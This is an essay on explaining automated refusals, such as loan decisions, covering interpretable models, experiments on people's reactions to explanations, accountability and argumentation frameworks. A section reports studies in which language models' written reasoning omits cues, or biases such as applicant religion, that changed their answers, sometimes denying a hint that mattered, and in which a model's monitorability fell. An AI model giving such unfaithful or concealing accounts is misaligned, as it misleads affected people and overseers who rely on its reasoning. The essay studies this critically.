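The usual objection to readable models is that they won't work for every kind of data. Nobody has a short formula for finding a tumour in a scan, where a single pixel means nothing without the pixels around it. A readable model may also take experts longer to build, and it becomes harder to read as it grows. The eldercare robot's principle, for example, has ten clauses with seven numbers each. Liao and colleagues concede that a trace of logical steps will always be opaque to some people, even if it is transparent to others.

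For credit, Rudin seems to have the stronger argument, at least as a starting point. A lender that prefers an opaque model should also have to build a readable one and show how much worse it predicts. A large difference may justify the opaque model, but a few loans in ten thousand would hardly outweigh sending people like Ana after the wrong income.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can recommend a refusal and then produce a fluent paragraph of reasons for it. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, also write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This working may not show how the model reached its answer, though it is easy to read it that way.

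A model's written reasoning is also text, and developers train models to produce text that people approve of. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when users prompt ordinary language models to think out loud, the pressure to look helpful and harmless shapes the models' reasoning as much as anything else they write. A model that refused an applicant a loan because of her religion might therefore cite her debts, which would look like an acceptable reason.

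Researchers test for this in roughly the way that exposed the three false letters:

1. Put a question to the model and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with one addition that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B.
3. Pick out the cases in which the answer moves to B.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the remark as an influence.

If the remark changes 20 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions it in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%. The other 80 answers don't count, because a faithful account doesn't need to mention something that had no effect.

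According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 by planting cues in questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an account that looks thorough may still be unfaithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes outputs that denied the question contained a hint even though the hint had demonstrably affected the answer.

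Young has since repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint. Hints that worked appeared in the reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was about 54% for hints that the user favoured an answer, which exploit language models' tendency to agree (sycophancy).

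The top of that range is much higher than the figures from 2025, so low rates aren't inevitable. But the rates are hard to measure precisely. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 changed answers produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, because people and programs can reasonably disagree about what counts as admitting an influence.

Another of Young's results matters more to someone in Ana's position, because a refused applicant would normally see only the final answer and not the working. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the working in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

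### Loans, jobs and university places

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a similar test on seven language models, using decisions about loans, job interviews and university places rather than exam questions. For the loan decisions, they used 2,500 invented applications, and a program made two versions of each that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing.

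A language model's decisions can also vary by chance, so one changed decision proves little. The researchers therefore counted changes in both directions. If religion made no difference, the number of applications that succeeded only in one version would be about the same as the number that succeeded only in the other. They reported a hidden influence when the imbalance was too large to be due to chance and the reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

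Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one, or about 93 more loans in 2,500. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem when it refused one and said good credit outweighed them when it approved the other, though either letter would have looked sensible on its own.

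Five of the seven models favoured women for loans without citing gender as a reason. Two approved formally written applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Ana would have no way of knowing that a more formal letter might have helped her.

These effects are small, and most applications got the same decision either way. The loan applications were synthetic, and changing one detail sometimes changes another, since a new first name can suggest a different age or class as well as a different sex. The researchers discarded 42% of their candidate factors for reasons like this. The test shows only that the stated reasons left out certain influences, not which of those influences are unfair.

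The method can also miss hidden biases, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. It tests only the factors that the program proposes, and when the researchers deliberately gave a model hidden biases, it caught 85% of them. It also counts any mention of a factor as disclosure. The reasoning of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, often mentioned an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant. The researchers counted this as disclosure, even though the background may still have influenced the decision.

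All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones don't necessarily do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the technical document for the release calls the decrease "substantial".

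OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on reading their reasoning.

Those tests weren't about loans, and monitoring a system differs from explaining its decisions. An engineer who reads thousands of transcripts can learn a lot even if the written reasoning only sometimes shows the system's real reasons, because one revealing line may be enough to start an investigation. Ana has only one letter, and if it leaves out the factor that led to her rejection, it doesn't help her that other people's letters were more complete.

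### What a lender can truthfully say

Ana's own lender can give her its reasons without qualification. It reached the decision by adding up points for her entries, so it can tell her the entries, the points for each and the total.

A lender that takes its reasons from an imitation of its model should call them estimates and say how often the imitation gets the decision wrong. It can answer the questions that matter most to an applicant more reliably by running an altered file through the model it actually uses. The second lender could then truthfully tell Ana that she would score 49 without the missed payment, and that she needs €3,050 a month if the entry stays. It can't honestly claim that a short list of reasons fully explains the decision.

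If a language model made the decision, the lender shouldn't present the paragraph the model wrote as the reason for the refusal. That paragraph wouldn't count as an explanation under the Dutch regulator's draft guidance. The lender can tell Ana what information and instructions it gave the model and what the model recommended. It can also repeat the decision with and without the missed-payment entry. If the model recommended refusal in 46 of 50 runs with the entry and 12 of 50 without it, the lender could say that the entry made a refusal much more likely.

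That would be true and useful, but Ana would also learn that even with a corrected file, she has roughly a one in four chance of refusal, depending on the run. Few lenders would want to sign such a letter. They could avoid it by using the language model only to read payslips and bank statements and fill in the three entries, and using the formula to calculate the score. Ana would then only need to check the entries against her original documents.

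## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A truthful explanation may still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers have tested explanations on people in many experiments, but they have measured different things and often called all of them success. In Ana's case, there are at least four:

- Understanding: she can work out how her score would change if her income or her file were different.
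- Trust: she believes that the lender's system is reliable and that the lender treated her fairly.
- Quality of decisions: a caseworker who reads the explanation approves and refuses the right people more often, or Ana chooses better what to do next.
- Ability to challenge: she notices the false entry and tells someone who can remove it.

A good letter can raise some of these and lower others. When Ana reads that she lost ten points for missing a payment she actually made on time, she understands the refusal better and can challenge it, but she will probably trust the lender less. A researcher who measured only trust would count that letter as a failure.

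In the experiments below, people could read an explanation but not reply to it.

### Losing an imagined court case

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, reports their average answers on seven-point scales:

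| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations clearly changed how people felt, but the release's title overstates the result. The midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, so people who got an explanation were barely on the trusting side by one measure and still on the distrustful side by the other. They still leaned towards appealing.

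The two explanations had surprisingly similar effects. Describing how the AI works lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and explaining the recommendation itself lowered it by 0.93 points. A description of how an AI works presumably gives people little help in judging whether it went wrong in a particular case. If people had given up on appealing because they could see that the ruling was correct, explaining the recommendation should have had a much larger effect than describing the AI.

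The researchers offer another interpretation, that an explanation makes people feel the court respects them. They calculate that feeling respected accounts for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found something similar without AI. People who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The effect was weaker among people who blamed their result on outside causes. Ana might be one of them, since she can blame a credit agency's mistake.

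The press release gives average answers, but not their spread or the texts that people read. *Professor Brian Barry*, Trinity College Dublin's list of the law professor's publications, includes a 2025 workshop paper on the same question, "Explanation matters", which is probably an earlier version of the study.

### Is it good if fewer people appeal?

An appeal can be expensive and cause months of worry, and it takes up time that a court could spend on other people. An explanation that convinces someone a ruling was right, so that she doesn't appeal, helps her if it really was right, but if it was wrong, she may lose her best chance of getting it overturned. In Idaho, a letter that persuaded people to accept their care budgets would have left many of them with less care than they could have got by objecting.

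The average intention to appeal can't tell us which of these happened. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and tries out two letters, with these invented results:

| | Appeals from 950 people rightly refused | Appeals from 50 people wrongly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Soothing letter | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Informative letter | 360 | 40 | 400 |

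When the lender explains nothing, 20 wrongly refused people do not appeal. That number rises to 30 after the soothing letter and falls to 10 after the informative one. The lender's managers might still consider the two letters equally good, because both reduce appeals by a third.

Researchers could detect this difference by giving some participants a correct decision and others a wrong one, each with or without an explanation, and counting the appeals in each group. They would then subtract the appeal rate for correct decisions from the rate for wrong ones. The gap is zero without an explanation, since 60% of both groups appeal, and also zero with the soothing letter, since 40% of both appeal. With the informative letter, 80% of people appeal wrong decisions and 38% appeal correct ones, a gap of 42 points.

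The Dublin press release doesn't mention any such comparison. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, studies explanations together with the accuracy of a system's output, but it looks at effects on trust and people's expectations, not at appeals.

Ana's case would be hard to classify even in this design. The lender would have refused her even without the false entry, so a researcher who looked only at outcomes would count her complaint as a needless appeal. But she has good reason to want the entry removed, especially since it may be hurting her with other lenders. An experiment should also include false facts that don't change the result, and record whether people object to them.

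### Explanations with nothing in them

If people mainly respond to the courtesy of an explanation, an empty one might work just as well. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested this on 120 people at a library copy machine in the 1970s. When a researcher asked to go first with five pages, 60% agreed. When she added that she was in a rush, 94% agreed, and when she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies, 93% did.

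In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. A third of the people saw no explanations, a third saw real ones that described what the app calculated from the mother's details, and a third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

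People who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones, and said they understood the app about as well. Their trust was generally higher than that of people who saw no explanations. None of the ten people without explanations picked the salad, compared with four of the ten in each of the other groups. The groups were small and everyone had a background in IT, so these results are only suggestive.

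A larger experiment compared what people felt with what they had learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans when people in invented cases should start to claim Social Security, the US public pension. Someone who claims later gets larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long they live. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also got empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Another got explanations the researchers call actionable, which gave the reason, for example that a person with a long life should wait because the monthly payments will be larger. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

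| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 years |
| Empty explanation | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanation | 2.52 years |

The empty explanations were no better than none. The actionable ones helped a little, but the gain over no explanation was statistically clear only in the bonuses people earned for accuracy, not in their errors. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whichever kind of explanation it gave them.

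That last result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured satisfaction by averaging agreement with three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. When they asked whether the explanations had helped people understand, the result was inconclusive, so participants may have had some sense of the difference. The researchers had also expected empty explanations to make people more satisfied with their practice than no explanation did, but they did not. Still, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people have learned anything.

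People's own ratings of their understanding aren't much more reliable. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people rated their understanding of a system lower after taking a test on it.

A lender could easily write Ana an uninformative letter: "We refused your application because your score did not meet our lending criteria." This is true, polite and worded as an explanation, but she already knew she had not met the criteria.

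### Explanations fitted to the reader

A lender might also choose its reasons to suit whoever reads them. Suppose Ana's recent move lowered her score far more than her income did, but the caseworker reviewing her refusal cares most about income. If the software lists income first, the caseworker may find the refusal sensible and never ask why she moved.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 people online. Participants first made decisions without AI, which let the researchers infer what each person considered important. Participants then made 50 more decisions with an AI's prediction and an explanation of it. The explanations blended the AI's real criteria with the participant's own in five proportions, from entirely the AI's to entirely the participant's. The predictions stayed the same, and participants didn't know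 that the researchers had altered the explanations.

When participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, they agreed with the AI more often once their own criteria made up at least three quarters of the blend. When they predicted whether someone would want a second date, a quarter was enough. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, the altered explanations didn't change how often they agreed with the AI, but did make them more trusting and more satisfied.

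People were harder to sway about defendants, which is reassuring. But explanations that misstated the system's criteria still made them trust it more, and someone who uses it every day might eventually check it less. When the researchers revealed what they had done, 71.8% objected to doing this in high-stakes cases like this one, and 95.2% said people should know about such adjustments.

Explanations can still differ from person to person. A lender can use simpler words for Ana than for an auditor, or begin with the fact only she can check. Those changes affect how the lender presents its reasons, whereas Yang and colleagues changed which reasons people saw. Their participants were also making decisions about other people, so someone in Ana's position might react differently to reasons chosen to match her own view of what matters.

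### Professionals who take advice from AI

An explanation could also help Ana without her reading it, if it lets a caseworker catch a mistake before the lender refuses her. The danger is over-reliance, where the caseworker accepts the system's advice when it is wrong.

Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington studied 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an MIT competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Wright (2026) writes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the results suggest people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation than when it only gives one.

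Here a decision counted as "correct" if it matched the view of four human experts. That standard is reasonable, but good judges can disagree about a new idea. Evaluators also have no record to check written reasons against, which may make those reasons especially persuasive.

Evidence about loans is closer to Ana's case but weaker. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study that gave 121 people recruited online an AI's advice on loan applications. Participants didn't need lending experience. They followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 62.5% of the time with one based on the inputs, like Ana's table of points. When the explanation was a prediction of how the loan would turn out, the rate was 70.9%. Individual results varied widely and each group had only about 40 people, so the increase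 could be due to chance. The pilot still gives no sign that a list of inputs helped anyone reject bad advice.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a similar result from two experiments on predictive policing software. No type of explanation made people's trust better match whether the system deserved it, though in the first experiment one type increased how much people said they trusted the system.

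Explanations ought to reduce over-reliance when they make an error easier to find. If a caseworker reads that a missed payment cost Ana ten points, he can ask the credit agency for the record or ask Ana for a bank statement. If he reads that her profile "suggests some financial instability", he can only judge whether that sounds plausible, and it usually will when he is looking at a refusal. Hunsicker and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that explanations might help people recognise inaccurate outputs, but the experiments above offer little support for this. Cau and Spano, who ran two studies on loan approval and job screening, also consider it unclear whether any particular type of explanation consistently improves decisions (*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*).

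The caseworker also has to read the explanation. In an experiment reported by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2025), participants acting as loan officers allocated a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they could. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more eager to see the prediction. Caseworkers who are paid by results might therefore want the risk score but not the explanation.

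### Imagined decisions and paid participants

Most of these participants had little at stake. Nobody in the Dublin study had lost a court case, and the people in the pension experiment were answering questions about strangers' retirement for a small bonus. Langer's empty reason worked for a small favour, and she thought people would consider a reason more carefully when they had cause to. Someone who has just been refused a loan may read the letter more critically than a volunteer would, or may be too upset to take it in. In Idaho, many recipients couldn't read their letters at all, and online panels are unlikely to include such people. Shymanski and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on earlier online tasks.

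Another drawback of imagined decisions, which may matter more, is that participants may have no way to notice a wrong fact in an explanation. Ana can spot the false entry because she knows she never missed a payment. Someone who imagines being refused a loan knows only what the researcher has told her, so she can judge only whether the explanation sounds good.

Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.

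### A test for explanations that serve the recipient

If explanations are meant to let people check a decision and object to it, researchers should test whether they do. An experiment could give each participant a folder of payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement, so that she knows the facts of "her" case as well as Ana knows hers, and then give her a refusal letter. Some letters would rely on a false entry, some would contain an arithmetic mistake, and some would be correct.

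To test understanding, the researchers could ask her what would happen if she earned €200 more. They could then let her accept the refusal or write an appeal, and have a reviewer who hasn't seen the letter judge whether the appeal identifies a real mistake. Some participants should get a letter with no real information, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, because a comparison with no letter can't separate the effect of the information from that of the courtesy of sending one.

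Such a test could also improve the wording. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could help agencies write refusals that tell people what evidence they would need to win an appeal. In Ana's case, the lender might ask for a bank statement showing that she made the payment on time. Researchers could count how many people send the right document when the refusal includes such a request and when it doesn't.

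Trust is still worth measuring, but a high score isn't always good. People who get a correct decision and a clear explanation should trust the lender more than people who can see from the letter that it used a false record. If both groups trust it equally, the explanation has reassured them but hasn't informed them. Similarly, people who think the lender owes Ana an answer even when nothing can change will care whether she feels respected, but they will also care whether the reasons she was given were true, which she can't report in a questionnaire.

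A lender could run part of this test on its own applicants. It could randomly send each refused applicant one of two versions of its refusal letter, both containing everything the law requires. Staff would then recheck the facts in a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged. The lender could use the results to estimate, for each version, how many people with a false entry on file did not challenge the refusal.

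## How can dialogue make a decision accountable?

A well-tested letter might lead Ana to the false entry and tell her where to write. Whether the lender then has to do anything about her reply is a question of accountability. People often use that word for any kind of openness, but in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, argues that it should mean something narrower: a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or journalist, or an institution, such as a court or audit office. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also fits a lender.

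A letter supplies only part of this. It can explain the refusal and offer some justification, but if the matter ends there, nobody can question the lender, judge its answer or make it change anything. Publishing more information doesn't fix this. Bovens considers transparency useful to a forum but doesn't count it as accountability, because it doesn't ensure that any particular forum will examine what an organisation publishes. He also excludes consultation. A lender may improve a score by asking tenants' groups for advice while designing it, but accountability comes afterwards, when someone has to defend what the lender did.

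Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Consequences can include blocking or amending a decision as well as punishment, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions but still get results. Similarly, Ana can question the lender and form a judgement, but she needs somebody else to act on it.

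*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps and uses "answerability" for the first, giving reasons. Bovens links the word to the second, questioning. A lender could be answerable to Ana in the paper's sense without ever reading her reply. The moral argument for answerability described earlier requires both steps.

### Why one answer is rarely enough

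Asking questions would help Ana even if she didn't want to hold anyone to account. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) cites two of his findings: people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they pass on explanations in conversation. Miller also found that people explain an event by mentioning one or two of its many causes.

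Whoever writes a letter has to guess which comparison the reader has in mind. Ana may want to know why the lender refused her and not her neighbour, who also earns €2,200 but scores 64 because he has lived at his address for four years and has no missed payments. Her income doesn't explain that difference, which comes entirely from the address and the missed payment. If she wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, her income does matter, because a higher one would have been enough. She may also want to know why the lender didn't offer her a smaller loan. The formula doesn't include loan size, so a person would have to answer that.

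Conversation can also make up for a bad selection of reasons. If the lender mentions only Ana's address, she can ask whether anything else counted against her, and an honest answer would reveal the missed payment.

### Moves, commitments and the burden of proof

In ordinary conversation people can ignore a question or deny what they said five minutes ago. Researchers who formalise dialogue prevent this by treating it as a game, with a list of permitted moves and rules about what each move requires of the other side. A simple set for a dispute might look like this:

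| Move | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why | The other side must give a reason or withdraw its claim | Ana asks why she scored 39 |
| Give a reason | The speaker must be ready to defend it | The lender cites the missed payment |
| Challenge | The other side must produce evidence or answer the evidence against it | Ana sends a bank statement |
| Concede | The speaker accepts the other side's claim | The lender accepts that she paid on time |
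| Withdraw | The speaker gives up a claim and whatever rests on it | The lender drops the missed payment and the score of 39 |

The rules also require a record of commitments, a running list of what each side has claimed or conceded and not yet withdrawn. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed such lists in 1970. They cover only what people say, so nobody has to work out what the lender believes. Once the lender has withdrawn the score of 39, its list contains a corrected score of 49 and a pass mark of 50. If it then writes that it really refused Ana because of her employment history, she can see from the list that this reason is new and ask where it came from. Without the list, the lender could give another reason each time she disproved one.

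The burden of proof determines who has to supply evidence, and so who loses when there isn't any. Suppose Ana no longer has the bank statement and the credit agency has only the entry itself. The entry stays on file if she must prove it false, but is removed if the lender must prove it true. It seems fair to put the burden on whoever relies on a claim and can most easily get the evidence. The lender should therefore have to support the entry, and Ana should have to show why she moved. The lender should make that easy, for instance by accepting a short letter from a refuge, since a demand for police records could deter or endanger her.

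In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Nir Oren use dialogue to find where two accounts of an event differ. They study programs that choose actions based on their beliefs and a set of plans. Each participant in the dialogue has a record of what the program believed, what happened and which plans it followed. The two reveal their records piece by piece until they find a difference or establish that there is none. Ana and the lender could compare their records of her application in the same way. They would agree about her income and address but disagree about the payment.

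This method finds the disagreement but doesn't show who is right. It is still useful, because if the two records match throughout, Ana knows that she disagrees with the rule and can stop looking for mistakes in her file.

### Ana's dispute as a set of arguments

After both sides have made several claims, it can be hard to tell whether the refusal still stands. An argumentation framework provides a way to work it out. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the idea in 1995. Ana's dispute has four arguments:

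- A, from the lender: refuse the loan, because the score is 39.
- B, from Ana: that refusal is unfounded, because the missed payment is an error. B attacks A.
- C, from the lender: the error makes no difference, because the corrected score is 49, which is still too low. C attacks B.
- D, from Ana: her short stay should not count against her, because it says nothing about repayment when a tenant fled violence. D attacks A and C.

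Liao and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attack, and Ana uses two of them. With B, she undermines A by denying one of its premises. With D, she undercuts A and C by accepting that she has lived at her address for only a year but denying that this supports a refusal. A third kind, rebutting, means arguing directly for the opposite conclusion.

Dung's definitions determine which arguments survive. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. To find it, one can proceed as follows:

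1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has only rejected attackers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes, and leave the rest undecided.

Nothing attacks D, so it is in. D attacks A and C, so both are out. Only C attacks B, so B is in. The grounded extension is {B, D}, so the refusal is not upheld.

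Now the lender adds E, evidence that a short stay also predicts default among tenants who fled violence. E attacks D, and nothing attacks E, so D is out. That means C is in again, and because C attacks B, B is out. Both of A's attackers are now out, so A is in again. The grounded extension is now {A, C, E}, and the refusal stands.

That B is out means only that the error isn't enough to overturn the refusal, not that Ana missed a payment after all. Oddly, A comes back even though it cites a score of 39, which the lender no longer believes. A careful lender would withdraw A and restate the refusal with the score of 49. The calculation doesn't do that by itself, nor does it correct the file.

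It does show that the dispute now depends on E, which somebody can check. Ana's lender never asked applicants why they moved, so it probably has no figures of its own. Suppose it finds a study of 40 tenants who had recently fled violence, 6 of whom defaulted on a loan. That is 15%, well above the lender's limit of 10%. But with only 40 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The study also includes nobody who fled years ago, so it can't show that the short stay made a difference. Ana's adviser could add these objections as F, which attacks E. If nobody answers F, then E is out, D and B are in, and the refusal falls again.

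The calculation treats every attack as decisive, so whoever adds the last unanswered argument wins, even if that argument is terrible. The lender could attack D by claiming that computers are always objective, and the refusal would stand. People still have to decide which arguments are good enough to include in the framework.

They also have to decide what happens when neither side has good evidence. If D and E attack each other, every argument has an attacker, so the procedure can't start and the grounded extension is empty. Two larger sets, {B, D} and {A, C, E}, are each internally consistent, but the framework gives no reason to prefer either. A burden of proof settles it, because Ana wins if the lender must prove that short stays matter for people like her and loses if she must prove that they don't.

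### The Jiminy advisor

A legislator, a domestic violence charity and other borrowers might also have norms that bear on Ana's case, alongside those of Ana and the lender. The Jiminy advisor is a design for a program that combines the norms of several stakeholders and recommends an action to an autonomous system.

In the 2019 version, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal where the family lives. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Three stakeholders supply norms:

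- The family's norms say that the parents should know about bad behaviour, and that once they know, the house should not call the police. The child adds that medical use would not be illegal.
- The manufacturer's norms say that the house should obey the law and be good to customers, which includes not reporting them unless the law requires it.
- The law's norms say that a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and that the house should alert the police to illegal behaviour.

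The house has detected that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. The law's argument for calling the police then conflicts with the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer. The grounded extension contains only the observation that the smoking is recreational. Liao and colleagues therefore use preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict with each other and that counter every attack on them. One of the two preferred extensions favours calling the police, and the other opposes it.

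To choose between them, the program compares the values behind each set. From most to least important, the values are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers and health. One method compares the most important value on each side. The side supported by legality wins, so the house calls the police. Another method compares the least important value on each side, which is health in both cases, so the result is a tie.

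The ranking and the method of comparison settled the matter, not the arguments themselves, and somebody had chosen both before the incident. The paper assumes that a ranking is available and suggests that certification authorities might eventually supply one. The house could show the parents exactly which argument won and why the others lost, but if they asked why legality outranks their autonomy, it could only repeat the ranking.

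*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the later version, which ranks the stakeholders only after everything else has failed. The program first checks whether the stakeholders' own positions conflict. If they do, it puts all their arguments into one framework. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, it pools the norms, so that a single argument can use norms from different stakeholders. If the conflict still remains, it applies rules about whose norms take priority, such as one that puts the law above the user when the device has detected a serious danger.

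One example is a smart speaker that collects data from a household and comes across a threat to society. The household wants the speaker to protect its privacy, but also to report such threats. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally. In one variant of the example, a legal norm permits such a business not to protect users' privacy. Neither norm defeats the argument for privacy alone, but together they do, so the program recommends complying with the law and reporting the threat. In the main version, the legal norm instead requires the business to follow the GDPR. Pooling the norms then makes the conflict worse, and the speaker has to choose among three incompatible sets of duties.

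Pooling might still help someone like Ana. Suppose the lender's policy is to disregard events outside an applicant's control, and under the charity's norms, fleeing a violent home is such an event. Together, these imply that the lender should disregard her move, which doesn't follow from either party's norms alone. The lender would find it awkward to reject a conclusion that rests partly on its own policy.

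The stakeholders don't take part in this debate. The program contains a model of each one's norms, written in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an artificial agent may have to reason in real time, so stakeholders can't just send it their views in a messaging app. That is a fair reason when a smart home has detected smoke. By Bovens's definition, though, Jiminy is a form of consultation, because the stakeholders contribute before the decision and nobody has to answer to them afterwards. A lender has time to ask Ana, and norms written in advance would not include the reason she moved.

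### Does contestable AI need argumentation?

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) want to use argumentation for the entire process of challenging a decision. They think this process has four requirements: the system must explain its decision, the person must have grounds for her challenge, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the challenge shows to be wrong.

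They also use the example of a loan. Under the lender's rules, someone who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only continuously employed people get loans. The lender refuses an applicant who took parental leave. A feature attribution would show her that career breaks counted against her. The rules would also show her that the lender's definition of continuous employment treats parental leave like any other gap, and she could object to that. The lender could then add an exception for parental leave.

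Ana's objection about her move is of this kind, and argumentation suits it well. But in a footnote, the paper sets aside challenges to the input data as "trivial", because correcting an input doesn't require changing the model. The correction is easy to compute, but the false entry matters a lot to Ana, and her difficulty is getting somebody to believe her.

The argument for computational argumentation is that a single format can represent the system's reasons, the person's objections and the corrections that follow. The position paper shows less than its title claims, and it concedes that a complete system would take considerable engineering and that other logical methods could help with parts of the job. People also contested decisions for centuries without formal argument graphs. But a framework adds a check on the reviewer. If a lender handles thousands of complaints, a program can flag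 every refusal that still has an unanswered objection. This would be useful even if people wrote all the arguments and judged all the evidence.

### Asking a machine

Few applicants will want to write out which argument attacks which, so researchers have built tools that accept questions in ordinary language. TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model to translate a question into a command, runs the command on the model it is explaining, and puts the result into a sentence. Most of the health workers who tried it said they would prefer it to a conventional dashboard.

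With a tool like this, Ana could ask what would happen if she earned €2,500 a month. The program would change her income, recalculate the score and report 45 points. The score comes from the lender's rule, so the answer is faithful as long as the program interprets her question correctly. If it mistakenly removed her missed payment as well, it would report 55, which is correct for those changes but doesn't answer her question. It should therefore show her which entries it changed.

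Current language models can hold such a conversation far more fluently, but they can also do it without using the scoring rule, and Ana could not easily tell the difference. If the model makes up its answers from what usually appears in refusal letters, she again gets reasons that only sound right, and more of them. A lender that uses a language model this way should connect it to the actual rule and her actual file, and keep the results of each calculation so that somebody can compare them with the model's answers.

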